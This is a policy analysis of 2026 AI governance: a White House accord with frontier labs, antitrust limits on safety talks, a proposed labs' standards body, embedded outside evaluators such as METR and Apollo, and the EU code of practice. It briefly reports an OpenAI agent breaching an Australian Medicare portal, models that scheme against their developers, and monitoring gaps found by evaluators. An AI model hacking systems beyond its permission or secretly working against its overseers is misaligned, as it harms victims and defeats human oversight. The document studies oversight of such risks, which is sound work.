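Trump calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and it has one page of text and one of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits, but the reported terms leave much to the company's discretion.

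| Layer | What the company promises | What it can still decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking other systems | Which tests to run, and what result would stop a release |
| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Who sits on the team, and how quickly staff must fix a problem |
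| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent assessor judge whether the controls work | Whom to hire, what to show them, and whether to publish the findings |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and see that problems are fixed | Whether the committee can halt training or release |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and promised to take the steps either way.

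The design is sensible and resembles one that banks have long used, in which one team manages risks, another checks the first, and auditors check both. However, Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. The accord probably added little to the formal commitments of OpenAI, which already had a board committee for safety, or Anthropic, which already had rules for outside review of its Risk Reports.

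The outside auditor is the layer that matters most to people outside the company, because the other three consist of the company's own staff and directors. A hospital, for example, cannot check for itself whether a lab's controls work. But TechSpot points out that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. An auditor could therefore report a serious gap to the board without the hospital ever hearing of it.

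### What "morally binding" means in law

Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but courts normally cannot enforce a moral obligation. American courts generally treat a promise as a contract only if its terms are reasonably definite and each side gave something in exchange. "Robust" controls would be hard for a judge to define. Even when those conditions are met, courts may decline to find a contract if the parties made clear they intended no legal obligation. Trump's signature did not make the text law either, since Congress passed no statute and no agency adopted a rule.

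Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found that the signatories had announced no enforcement mechanism. If Meta never appointed an auditor, the other five companies could complain and Trump could criticise it on social media, but nobody could sue Meta for breaking the accord itself.

A public promise can still have indirect legal effects. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has often brought cases against companies that broke their own published privacy policies. If a lab falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could treat that as deception. Companies that sell shares also risk lawsuits from investors if they make false claims about their safeguards. Neither kind of case helps much against a company that does the bare minimum and describes it accurately.

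### A quick pact or an open process

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves some questions unanswered.

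The best case for the accord is that six companies can hire auditors this year, while the alternatives were slow. Congress was deadlocked. Duball quotes Johnson as calling agreement there "elusive" and saying that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI. An international deal looked even further away, and a treaty might take a decade or never arrive. The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump made clear he had little interest in further cooperation: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

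The accord also won the signatures of competitors who disagree sharply about safety and of a president who had recently threatened them. Trump or Musk might have dropped out of a longer negotiation with more participants.

The accord's value depends partly on whether anything follows it. Basu reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and contrasts this with Sacks, who treated the work as finished. Zuckerberg also called it a start. Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". If so, outsiders could still join that discussion, but nobody at the lunch explained how.

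Critics object to both the content and the process. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs, whose harms he thinks fall on the public. Austin objects mainly that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions in private meetings without political accountability. She quotes Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Polls suggest that many Americans disagree and would accept slower progress in return for independent safety standards.

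The speed argument justifies a voluntary pact better than a closed one. The published terms include no starting date, so two weeks of public comment would have delayed very little. They also contain nothing secret. The administration could have posted a draft and read the replies before the lunch. The risk would have been political, because a public draft would also have given opponents inside the government time to organise.

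### The task force and the FTC inquiry

At the lunch Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would consult industry before choosing someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members are Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

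Trump also promised that the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies. This is the closest either negotiation has come to consulting the public, but the promise came after the signing and left it largely unclear how the task force would use the answers. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump had not explained what powers the group would have.

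The task force's four officials can meet in private because the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 exempts committees made up entirely of federal officials. The act generally requires advisory committees with members from outside the government to have a balanced membership and hold open meetings. If Trump also created the ten-person committee and gave company executives seats on it, the act might require him to balance them with other interests.

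The FTC is a more powerful participant than the accord suggests. Weeks before the lunch, the agency had opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI's possible harms to consumers. Ferguson attended the signing and revealed the inquiry the next morning. Days later, Trump appointed him to the task force. He therefore helps manage the government's relationship with companies that his agency is investigating.

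This could benefit the public because the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, so Ferguson may know things about their safeguards that would never come out under the accord. Austin fears that the administration will instead use the inquiry as leverage, tolerating the self-regulation it likes and punishing any attempt to slow down. She quotes an FTC official who said, "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning." Winning a race is an odd priority for a consumer protection inquiry, but one remark is weak evidence of how the agency will use its findings.

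### Why competition law gets in the way of safety talks

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn some kinds almost automatically, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. A pact to delay better models could look like a restriction on output.

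A safety motive is not a reliable defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said that if competition itself was the problem, Congress would have to make the exception.

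Damages can be large because successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost each of 50 million subscribers $2 a month for a year, the loss would be $1.2 billion and the award $3.6 billion. A lab's lawyers might well advise executives to avoid the subject altogether.

Some safety talks between AI labs carry more antitrust risk than others. Engineers from two labs who compare ways of testing whether a model can hack into a hospital are probably fairly safe. Executives who agree not to release a new model before March face much more risk, even if the delay is a good idea. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

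Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18. They allege that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The suit faces a difficulty because competitors can make similar statements without agreeing on anything. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to offer facts suggesting an actual agreement for a case to go ahead.

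The lawsuit also gives a reason to doubt that more public influence would mean more caution. These subscribers are affected by safety decisions, and they object to a slowdown. A patients' association worried about hospital security might want the opposite, so an official who consulted "users" could hear either view depending on which group she called.

Austin thinks the accord looks like "a soft antitrust waiver" because it gives federal approval to regular meetings between competitors. It may make the companies less afraid of the FTC, whose chairman watched them sign, but it changes very little legally. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that they had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the scheme, because Congress had specified how to get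 an exemption. Subscribers, state governments or a later administration can still sue over what the companies agree at their meetings.

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Guidance could list topics that labs may safely discuss and would leave consumers free to sue over the rest.

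Letting outsiders into the meetings could also reduce the legal risk. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court refused to protect the steel companies from an antitrust claim, and stressed that private standard-setting needs procedures that stop interested companies from biasing the result. Meetings attended only by competitors are unlikely to meet that test. Giving independent engineers and customers real votes would make the standards easier to defend, but it would not legalise a plain agreement to hold back products.

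### What an outsider could have changed

A consumer group given the draft and two weeks to review it could have suggested improvements that would not have delayed any model. It might have asked for a deadline for each company to appoint an auditor, a published summary of the auditor's findings, and a rule that the auditor not get most of its income from the company. The companies could have refused these requests, but their refusal would have been public.

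People whose systems a model has broken into would have had a more specific request. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Under the accord, companies promise to prevent such hacking and fix the causes, but the reported terms include no duty to tell the victim, which an Australian official at the lunch would very likely have asked for.

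Outsiders would have had less influence on the largest disagreement, because Trump had already ruled out limits on development and comments from charities were unlikely to change his mind. The coalition's breadth was also not enough to get even the text of the testing framework released.

Some of the promises have been at least partly kept. Within a week, Trump appointed someone to lead on AI, as he had said he would. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. Both arrangements fit the accord's third layer, but the accord may not have caused them, since both labs had other reasons to seek outside scrutiny after a summer of accidents. It is harder to tell whether the other signatories have kept their promises, because they have no deadline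 and no duty to publish, and could fall behind without outsiders noticing.

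## A standards body and outside evaluators arranged by the labs

The White House accord let each company choose its own auditor and left the companies to work out safety standards at later meetings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning a body to write such standards, and several labs had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The public could learn more from either arrangement than from the accord, but the labs decide who takes part.

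### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's July proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. By early December they had not announced a launch.

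The labs had first wanted the government involved. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, which is compatible with 李's account. In both accounts, the plan lost the part that would have made the body accountable to elected officials.

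SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents, turn the labs' earlier promises into specific practices, and decide who is qualified to audit a lab. The working group had not settled whether SAFA should also test models itself. A centre in the Commerce Department already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt it has the resources to keep up.

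Accident-reporting rules matter a good deal to people outside the labs. SAFA could require labs to tell victims within days, instead of the months Australia waited after the Medicare breach, or it could let labs report only to one another.

The candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser reportedly include:

- Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
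- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor
- Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the evaluator METR
- Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's testing centre

The working group had not contacted everyone on its list, and some may no longer be under consideration. The reported candidates span both political parties and have a lot of technical knowledge between them, but none comes from a union, a consumer group or a patients' organisation. Barnes would also have an awkward double role if she took the post and stayed at METR, because SAFA would set the standards that METR has to meet.

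Membership is also undecided. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably be left out of the first round of assessments, although SAFA could include them once their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear instead that the standards will keep smaller competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his question about "who gets to participate" applies equally to noncommercial groups.

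### How the plan compares with FINRA

FINRA, which the labs name as their model, is a private organisation, but it gets its power from federal law. A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join, and FINRA can fine its members or expel them.

FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors on its board. Ten seats go to the industry and one to the chief executive, and public governors hold the rest. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms, so the largest firms cannot take them all. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker. However, the board appoints them and ordinary investors get no vote, so they are independent of the industry but do not really represent the public.

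The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It publishes FINRA's proposed rules, takes comments from anyone, and must approve most of the rules before they take effect. It can also rewrite existing rules, inspect FINRA and overturn its penalties. A firm that loses at the SEC can go to court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

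SAFA as planned resembles FINRA in that companies would set standards for their own industry and probably pay most of the cost, but it has no equivalent of the SEC, which oversees FINRA. The labs have not said how many board seats they would keep or whether public members would outnumber them, although Hassabis's original proposal included independent experts. Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers either. No law would oblige a lab to join, so a lab that disliked a ruling could leave unless a contract prevented it.

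Suppose SAFA drafted a rule giving hospitals two weeks' warning before the release of a model that finds software flaws. If SAFA worked like FINRA, a hospital association could read the draft, send the SEC its reasons for wanting two months, and expect the agency to address them before approving the rule. Under the current plan, the association would depend on SAFA to ask for its views. The labs could fix much of this without Congress by publishing drafts and giving outsiders a majority on the board, but they could not give themselves a supervisor with legal powers. That is why the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* treats voluntary commitments as only a start.

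### The Dumfries House Principles

A British initiative faced similar questions about participation. In September 2026, King Charles invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could agree on principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, then arranged further confidential talks. The resulting principles appeared on December 4. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes them as a guide to human values and limits that is not intended to prescribe a regulatory system.

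Accounts differ on who wrote and signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* says the foundation drafted them, and cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says the text was developed with the companies. The foundation says it "facilitated" the discussions, and its announcement mentions contributors but no signatures.

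Civil society groups, academics and philanthropists attended the launch reception at Buckingham Palace. It is unclear how many of them had worked on the text, and because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether a given sentence came from a charity or a company. The King mentioned "robust debate" and occasional disagreement but did not say over what. Confidentiality matters less here than it would for SAFA, since the principles are general and no auditor will apply them. Still, one principle calls for sharing AI's benefits and burdens fairly, and people who bear those burdens would have had relevant views on it.

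### Evaluators inside the labs

The labs' other response to demands for outside scrutiny is to embed evaluators inside their companies. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving these evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The company announced its terms a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people from METR got company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, got less access and narrower rights to publish.

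OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers, Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave, and Goodfire examines what happens inside them.

Evaluators had already published their own demands on September 18 in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which gathered more than 200 signatures. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so one of OpenAI's assessors had helped write the standard for judging OpenAI's terms.

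| | What the letter demands | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as highly privileged employees, except for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data | Employee-like, for six people | Depends on the scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Evaluators keep full editorial control and publish findings and evidence | METR publishes its own results and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
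| Redaction and delay | A time-limited process, only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |
| Range of evaluators | Several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints | Others take part on weaker terms | Four organisations take part |

As written, the terms meet much of what the letter asks for. The right to publish without a veto is especially valuable because the accord lets companies keep an auditor's findings private. The letter also asks for direct contact with the company's board and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. These are harder to arrange and probably matter most when an evaluator and a lab are in conflict.

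Researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, two American think tanks, wrote a second letter, *Trust Needs Evidence*, which came out in October. Its 141 signatories include people from companies and governments. Pielemeier (2026) reports in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* that the letter calls for shared standards that make results comparable between countries. Separately negotiated agreements do not make results comparable. If METR finds one lab's risk low and Apollo finds another's moderate, a reader cannot tell whether the labs' risks differ or only the evaluators' methods do. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

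In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. The letter would allow this, since intellectual property is one of its accepted reasons for redaction. METR was entitled to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see that they are taking a lot on trust.

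### Who chooses the evaluators

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab employees. The comparison with banking is weak on this point, because a bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot remove her.

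The article came out a month before Anthropic's terms, and the right to publish addresses part of its argument. A company that removed METR would now have to explain why. METR also did not act as if it feared losing its place at Anthropic, since it published a severe review of the company five days after the arrangement was announced.

Other evaluators may be less free to criticize the labs. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the funders that evaluators and labs share and the staff who have moved between them. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he argues that the forum's more detailed rules on conflicts of interest miss past consulting work and pending job offers, and cannot address an evaluator's wish to be invited back. That wish is the most serious problem because it affects honest evaluators who have no other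 tie to the company.

Some of the current choices also seem to conflict with the letter's recommendation that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier labs. Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint business group in 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, also invested that year in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. SAFA could accredit them, but the labs would then choose the people who decide which evaluators qualify. More companies will soon face the same choice. LaCasse reports that the White House task force has set deadlines for the accord, including December 31 for arranging outside evaluation, but nobody has said what happens to a company that misses them.

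### What the evaluators found, and what changed

In its October review, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

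This result is much less reassuring than "low risk" suggests, because models keep becoming more capable. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Even a careful reader of only the public report would have been too optimistic.

The best evidence that evaluators change what labs do comes from OpenAI. Outside testers reported gaps in the company's monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI now monitors more of its training runs. The change came after the testers' report and concerns the system they examined, which is consistent with their having influenced it. But OpenAI was also under pressure from its own accidents that summer, so it might have made the change anyway, though perhaps later.

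The evaluators' letter is harder to credit with the access itself, because Amodei and other lab leaders had called for embedded evaluators before it appeared, and its signatories began by welcoming those calls. The letter may have improved the terms, but no published draft shows what Anthropic or OpenAI would have offered without it.

Embedded evaluators do not decide anything either. METR sees far more than a group that a lab consults, but Anthropic's executives still decide whether to release a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on such decisions.

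### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

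The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak described being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

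The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A lab has to protect secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule for a good reason. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dispute may make other employees more careful, because they cannot easily tell which conversations are safe. In its letter, the forum asks for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but the letter's clause on retaliation protects only the evaluators. A written rule on what employees may tell an embedded evaluator would help both sides. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR a month later, so the dispute did not end that relationship.

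### Whether evaluators can stand in for affected people

For some dangers, evaluators are probably the best representatives affected people could have. A hospital patient and a METR researcher both want to know whether a model might escape its developers' control, and the researcher can read the secret evidence and understand it. A patients' association with its own seat would most likely have to hire a similar expert.

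The argument is weaker for harms that fall on particular groups. At OpenAI, the company and the assessor decide together what to test. Apollo's principles, for instance, deal with models that scheme against their developers, which has little to do with a teenager who confides in a chatbot. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people. Evaluators can choose to study such harms, and Transluce has announced a mental health evaluation. But bereaved families may know of warning signs that a test designer would not think to include.

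Evaluators also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, and neither could the engineers in Hassabis's plan. A software company and a rural hospital could accept all of METR's findings and still disagree about when to release a model.

Affected people also cannot replace an evaluator who serves them badly. Ayres and Braithwaite relied on competition between groups to allow such replacement, but here the labs choose among the competitors, so competition could instead reward the evaluators whom labs find easiest to work with.

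A division of labour would deal with some of these problems. For example, hospital security staff could send METR a list of nine types of equipment they worry about, and METR could reply that the lab had tested the model against four of them, without revealing how any attack worked. The hospitals could then press for the other five tests. METR would need permission to answer, and the hospitals would need some way to make the lab respond.

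People who favour this kind of cooperation have mostly worked apart from the evaluators. Pielemeier describes a third letter from October, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, whose 84 signatories come mainly from outside rich Western countries. They argue that assessments work better when companies, civil society, academics and technical experts develop the framework together. Relatively few people signed more than one of the letters he compared, which he takes as a sign of how little the groups coordinate.

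## The European Union's code of practice: a thousand participants and a separate channel for companies

The European Union consulted far more people on its rules for frontier AI than the US government did. From September 2024, nearly a thousand participants from companies, charities, universities and publishers could comment on drafts of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The companies that build these models also met the drafters separately. Campaigners say these meetings helped the companies weaken the code. The European Commission, the EU's executive, denies that it favoured anyone.

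### Why the AI Act relies on a voluntary code

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants. ChatGPT, released the following year, could be used for many purposes. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for the developers of general-purpose models, while France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation. In December 2023, after a negotiating session of about 36 hours, the two sides agreed to put a short list of duties in the law and leave the details to a code of practice.

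The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with copyright, and most providers to document their models for regulators and business customers. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also evaluate and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But the act gives little detail about which risks to test for or who should do the testing. Article 56 makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for getting a code written that covers such details. A company may ignore the code, but it must then show in some other way that it meets its duties.

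This was practical because testing methods were changing too fast for a statute that takes years to amend, and formal technical standards would not be ready when the duties began in August 2025. But a voluntary code achieves little if the main companies refuse to sign it, which gave them considerable bargaining power. The companies also faced a risk, because the Commission could impose common rules if the code failed.

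Article 56 also gives model providers a larger role than other participants. The AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up the code, while civil society, academics and other businesses "may support the process".

### How thirteen experts wrote the drafts

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* set out the procedure in July 2024. Individual experts could apply, as could organisations with relevant expertise that had joined the EU's register of lobbyists. Accepted applicants formed a plenary, which met only online, and chose among four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and test for systemic risk, how to reduce it, and how a company should manage it internally.

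The Office appointed thirteen academics and other independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They wrote the text in rounds:

1. The Office held a public consultation, which drew more than 430 responses, and the chairs used these in writing a first draft, published in November 2024.
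2. Participants discussed the draft in their working groups and could send written comments within two weeks.
3. Model providers discussed it with the chairs in workshops of their own.
4. The chairs combined the comments into a second draft in December and, after another round, a third in March 2025.
5. After a last round of comments, the chairs prepared the final text in private. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025.

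All participants, including the companies, were consulted, and none had a vote. But the companies could make their case better. In a two-hour online meeting of 250 people, each person could speak for less than 30 seconds, while in a workshop of 30 companies, each could speak for four minutes and answer a question.

The companies also started earlier. According to the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers had their first workshop on October 23, weeks before the first draft appeared. The third draft came out on March 11 and the working groups began discussing it in the week of March 17, so other participants, such as a charity with one person working on the subject, had less than a week to read it and prepare.

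The Office justified the workshops by saying that providers are the "main addressees" of the code. They would have to carry out its measures, and they could tell the chairs whether a proposed test was feasible. That is a fair reason to hear from them often, but it doesn't justify keeping the discussion from everyone else. In its call, the Office had promised to ensure transparency, for example by giving minutes of the workshops to all participants.

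### The campaign groups' investigation

In April 2025 two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, published an investigation of the process, *Coded for Privileged Access*. They interviewed insiders and obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments. Their sources said the minutes never reached the other participants.

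Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those reportedly invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations could attend only the plenaries and working groups. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on each other's, and meetings normally covered the ten most popular. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type comments. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up later to find allies.

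Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own, and they got one after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, said officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible. Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but this mattered little because participants did not vote.

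The investigation also looked at the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank Centre for European Policy Studies, all contractors that supported the drafting. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the think tank's paying members. Insiders said the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. With hundreds of submissions, these summaries can have some influence on what the chairs notice. Euronews (2025) reported that the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. But nobody has shown that a contractor distorted a comment, and a professor of public management told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

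Other parts of the investigation also need some caution. The groups that wrote it exist to expose corporate influence, several of their sources are anonymous, and the people they quote on the meetings come mostly from civil society and publishing. The Commission and the AI Office did not answer the groups' questions before publication, and no chair explains in the report why the text changed. The investigation is strong evidence of who could attend what and of what Google and Microsoft wanted, but weaker evidence that the companies' requests caused the changes.

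After the report came out, a Commission spokesperson replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call, in which it offered companies provider workshops in addition to the plenary. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain gave a better defence, telling the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise because the AI Act did not oblige the Office to include civil society at all.

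### Two provisions from the first draft to the last

The drafts show what happened to two concerns of people outside the companies: protecting fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, and having models evaluated by someone other than their developer.

| Version | Risks to fundamental rights | Outside evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Large-scale discrimination is on the main list of systemic risks | Independent experts should assess the riskiest models, where appropriate |
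| Second draft, December 2024 | Large-scale illegal discrimination stays on the main list, while many other rights risks go on an optional one | Providers should still bring in outside assessors |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Discrimination moves to the optional list | Providers must obtain an outside assessment, with exceptions for models that seem safe enough |
| Final code, July 2025 | Providers must consider risks to fundamental rights, but judge for themselves which are systemic | Providers must obtain an outside evaluation unless the model is as safe as an earlier one or they cannot find a qualified evaluator |

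Suppose thousands of employers sort job applications with software built on one model, and the model ranks women lower. The first two drafts would have required the model's provider to test for discrimination on this scale. The third would have required the provider to consider it only if the harm was "reasonably foreseeable" and specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Van der Geest pointed out that the provider would decide what was foreseeable.

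Google and Microsoft had both asked for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional. Their papers used identical wording, which the campaign groups treat as proof of coordination. The companies may equally have copied the sentence from a trade association, though that would also be joint lobbying. The change that followed closely matched their request, so the request may well have contributed to it.

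The chairs could also have reached the companies' conclusion by reading the AI Act's definition of systemic risks strictly. It covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can discriminate against women too. Civil society groups had a good answer, because the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and a model with hundreds of millions of users spreads a bias further than a small one. The text supports either reading, and in such cases more time with the drafters helps.

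Political pressure was also growing shortly before the third draft. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI, and President Trump threatened tariffs over foreign rules and fines for American technology companies. At the same summit Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for AI, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The US Mission to the EU also sent a letter opposing the code, but the letter became public only at the end of April, seven weeks after discrimination had moved to the optional list, so it is unlikely to explain the move.

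The final text partly reversed this change. Every provider must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is still not among them. But providers must also list other possible risks, starting from five broad types that include risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic. A provider can therefore no longer skip the question, although it can still conclude that the hiring problem is not systemic. Civil society groups had protested against the third draft in an open letter, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament had written to Virkkunen. Their pressure is a plausible cause of the partial reversal. The American letter had also arrived by then, but it evidently did not prevent the reversal.

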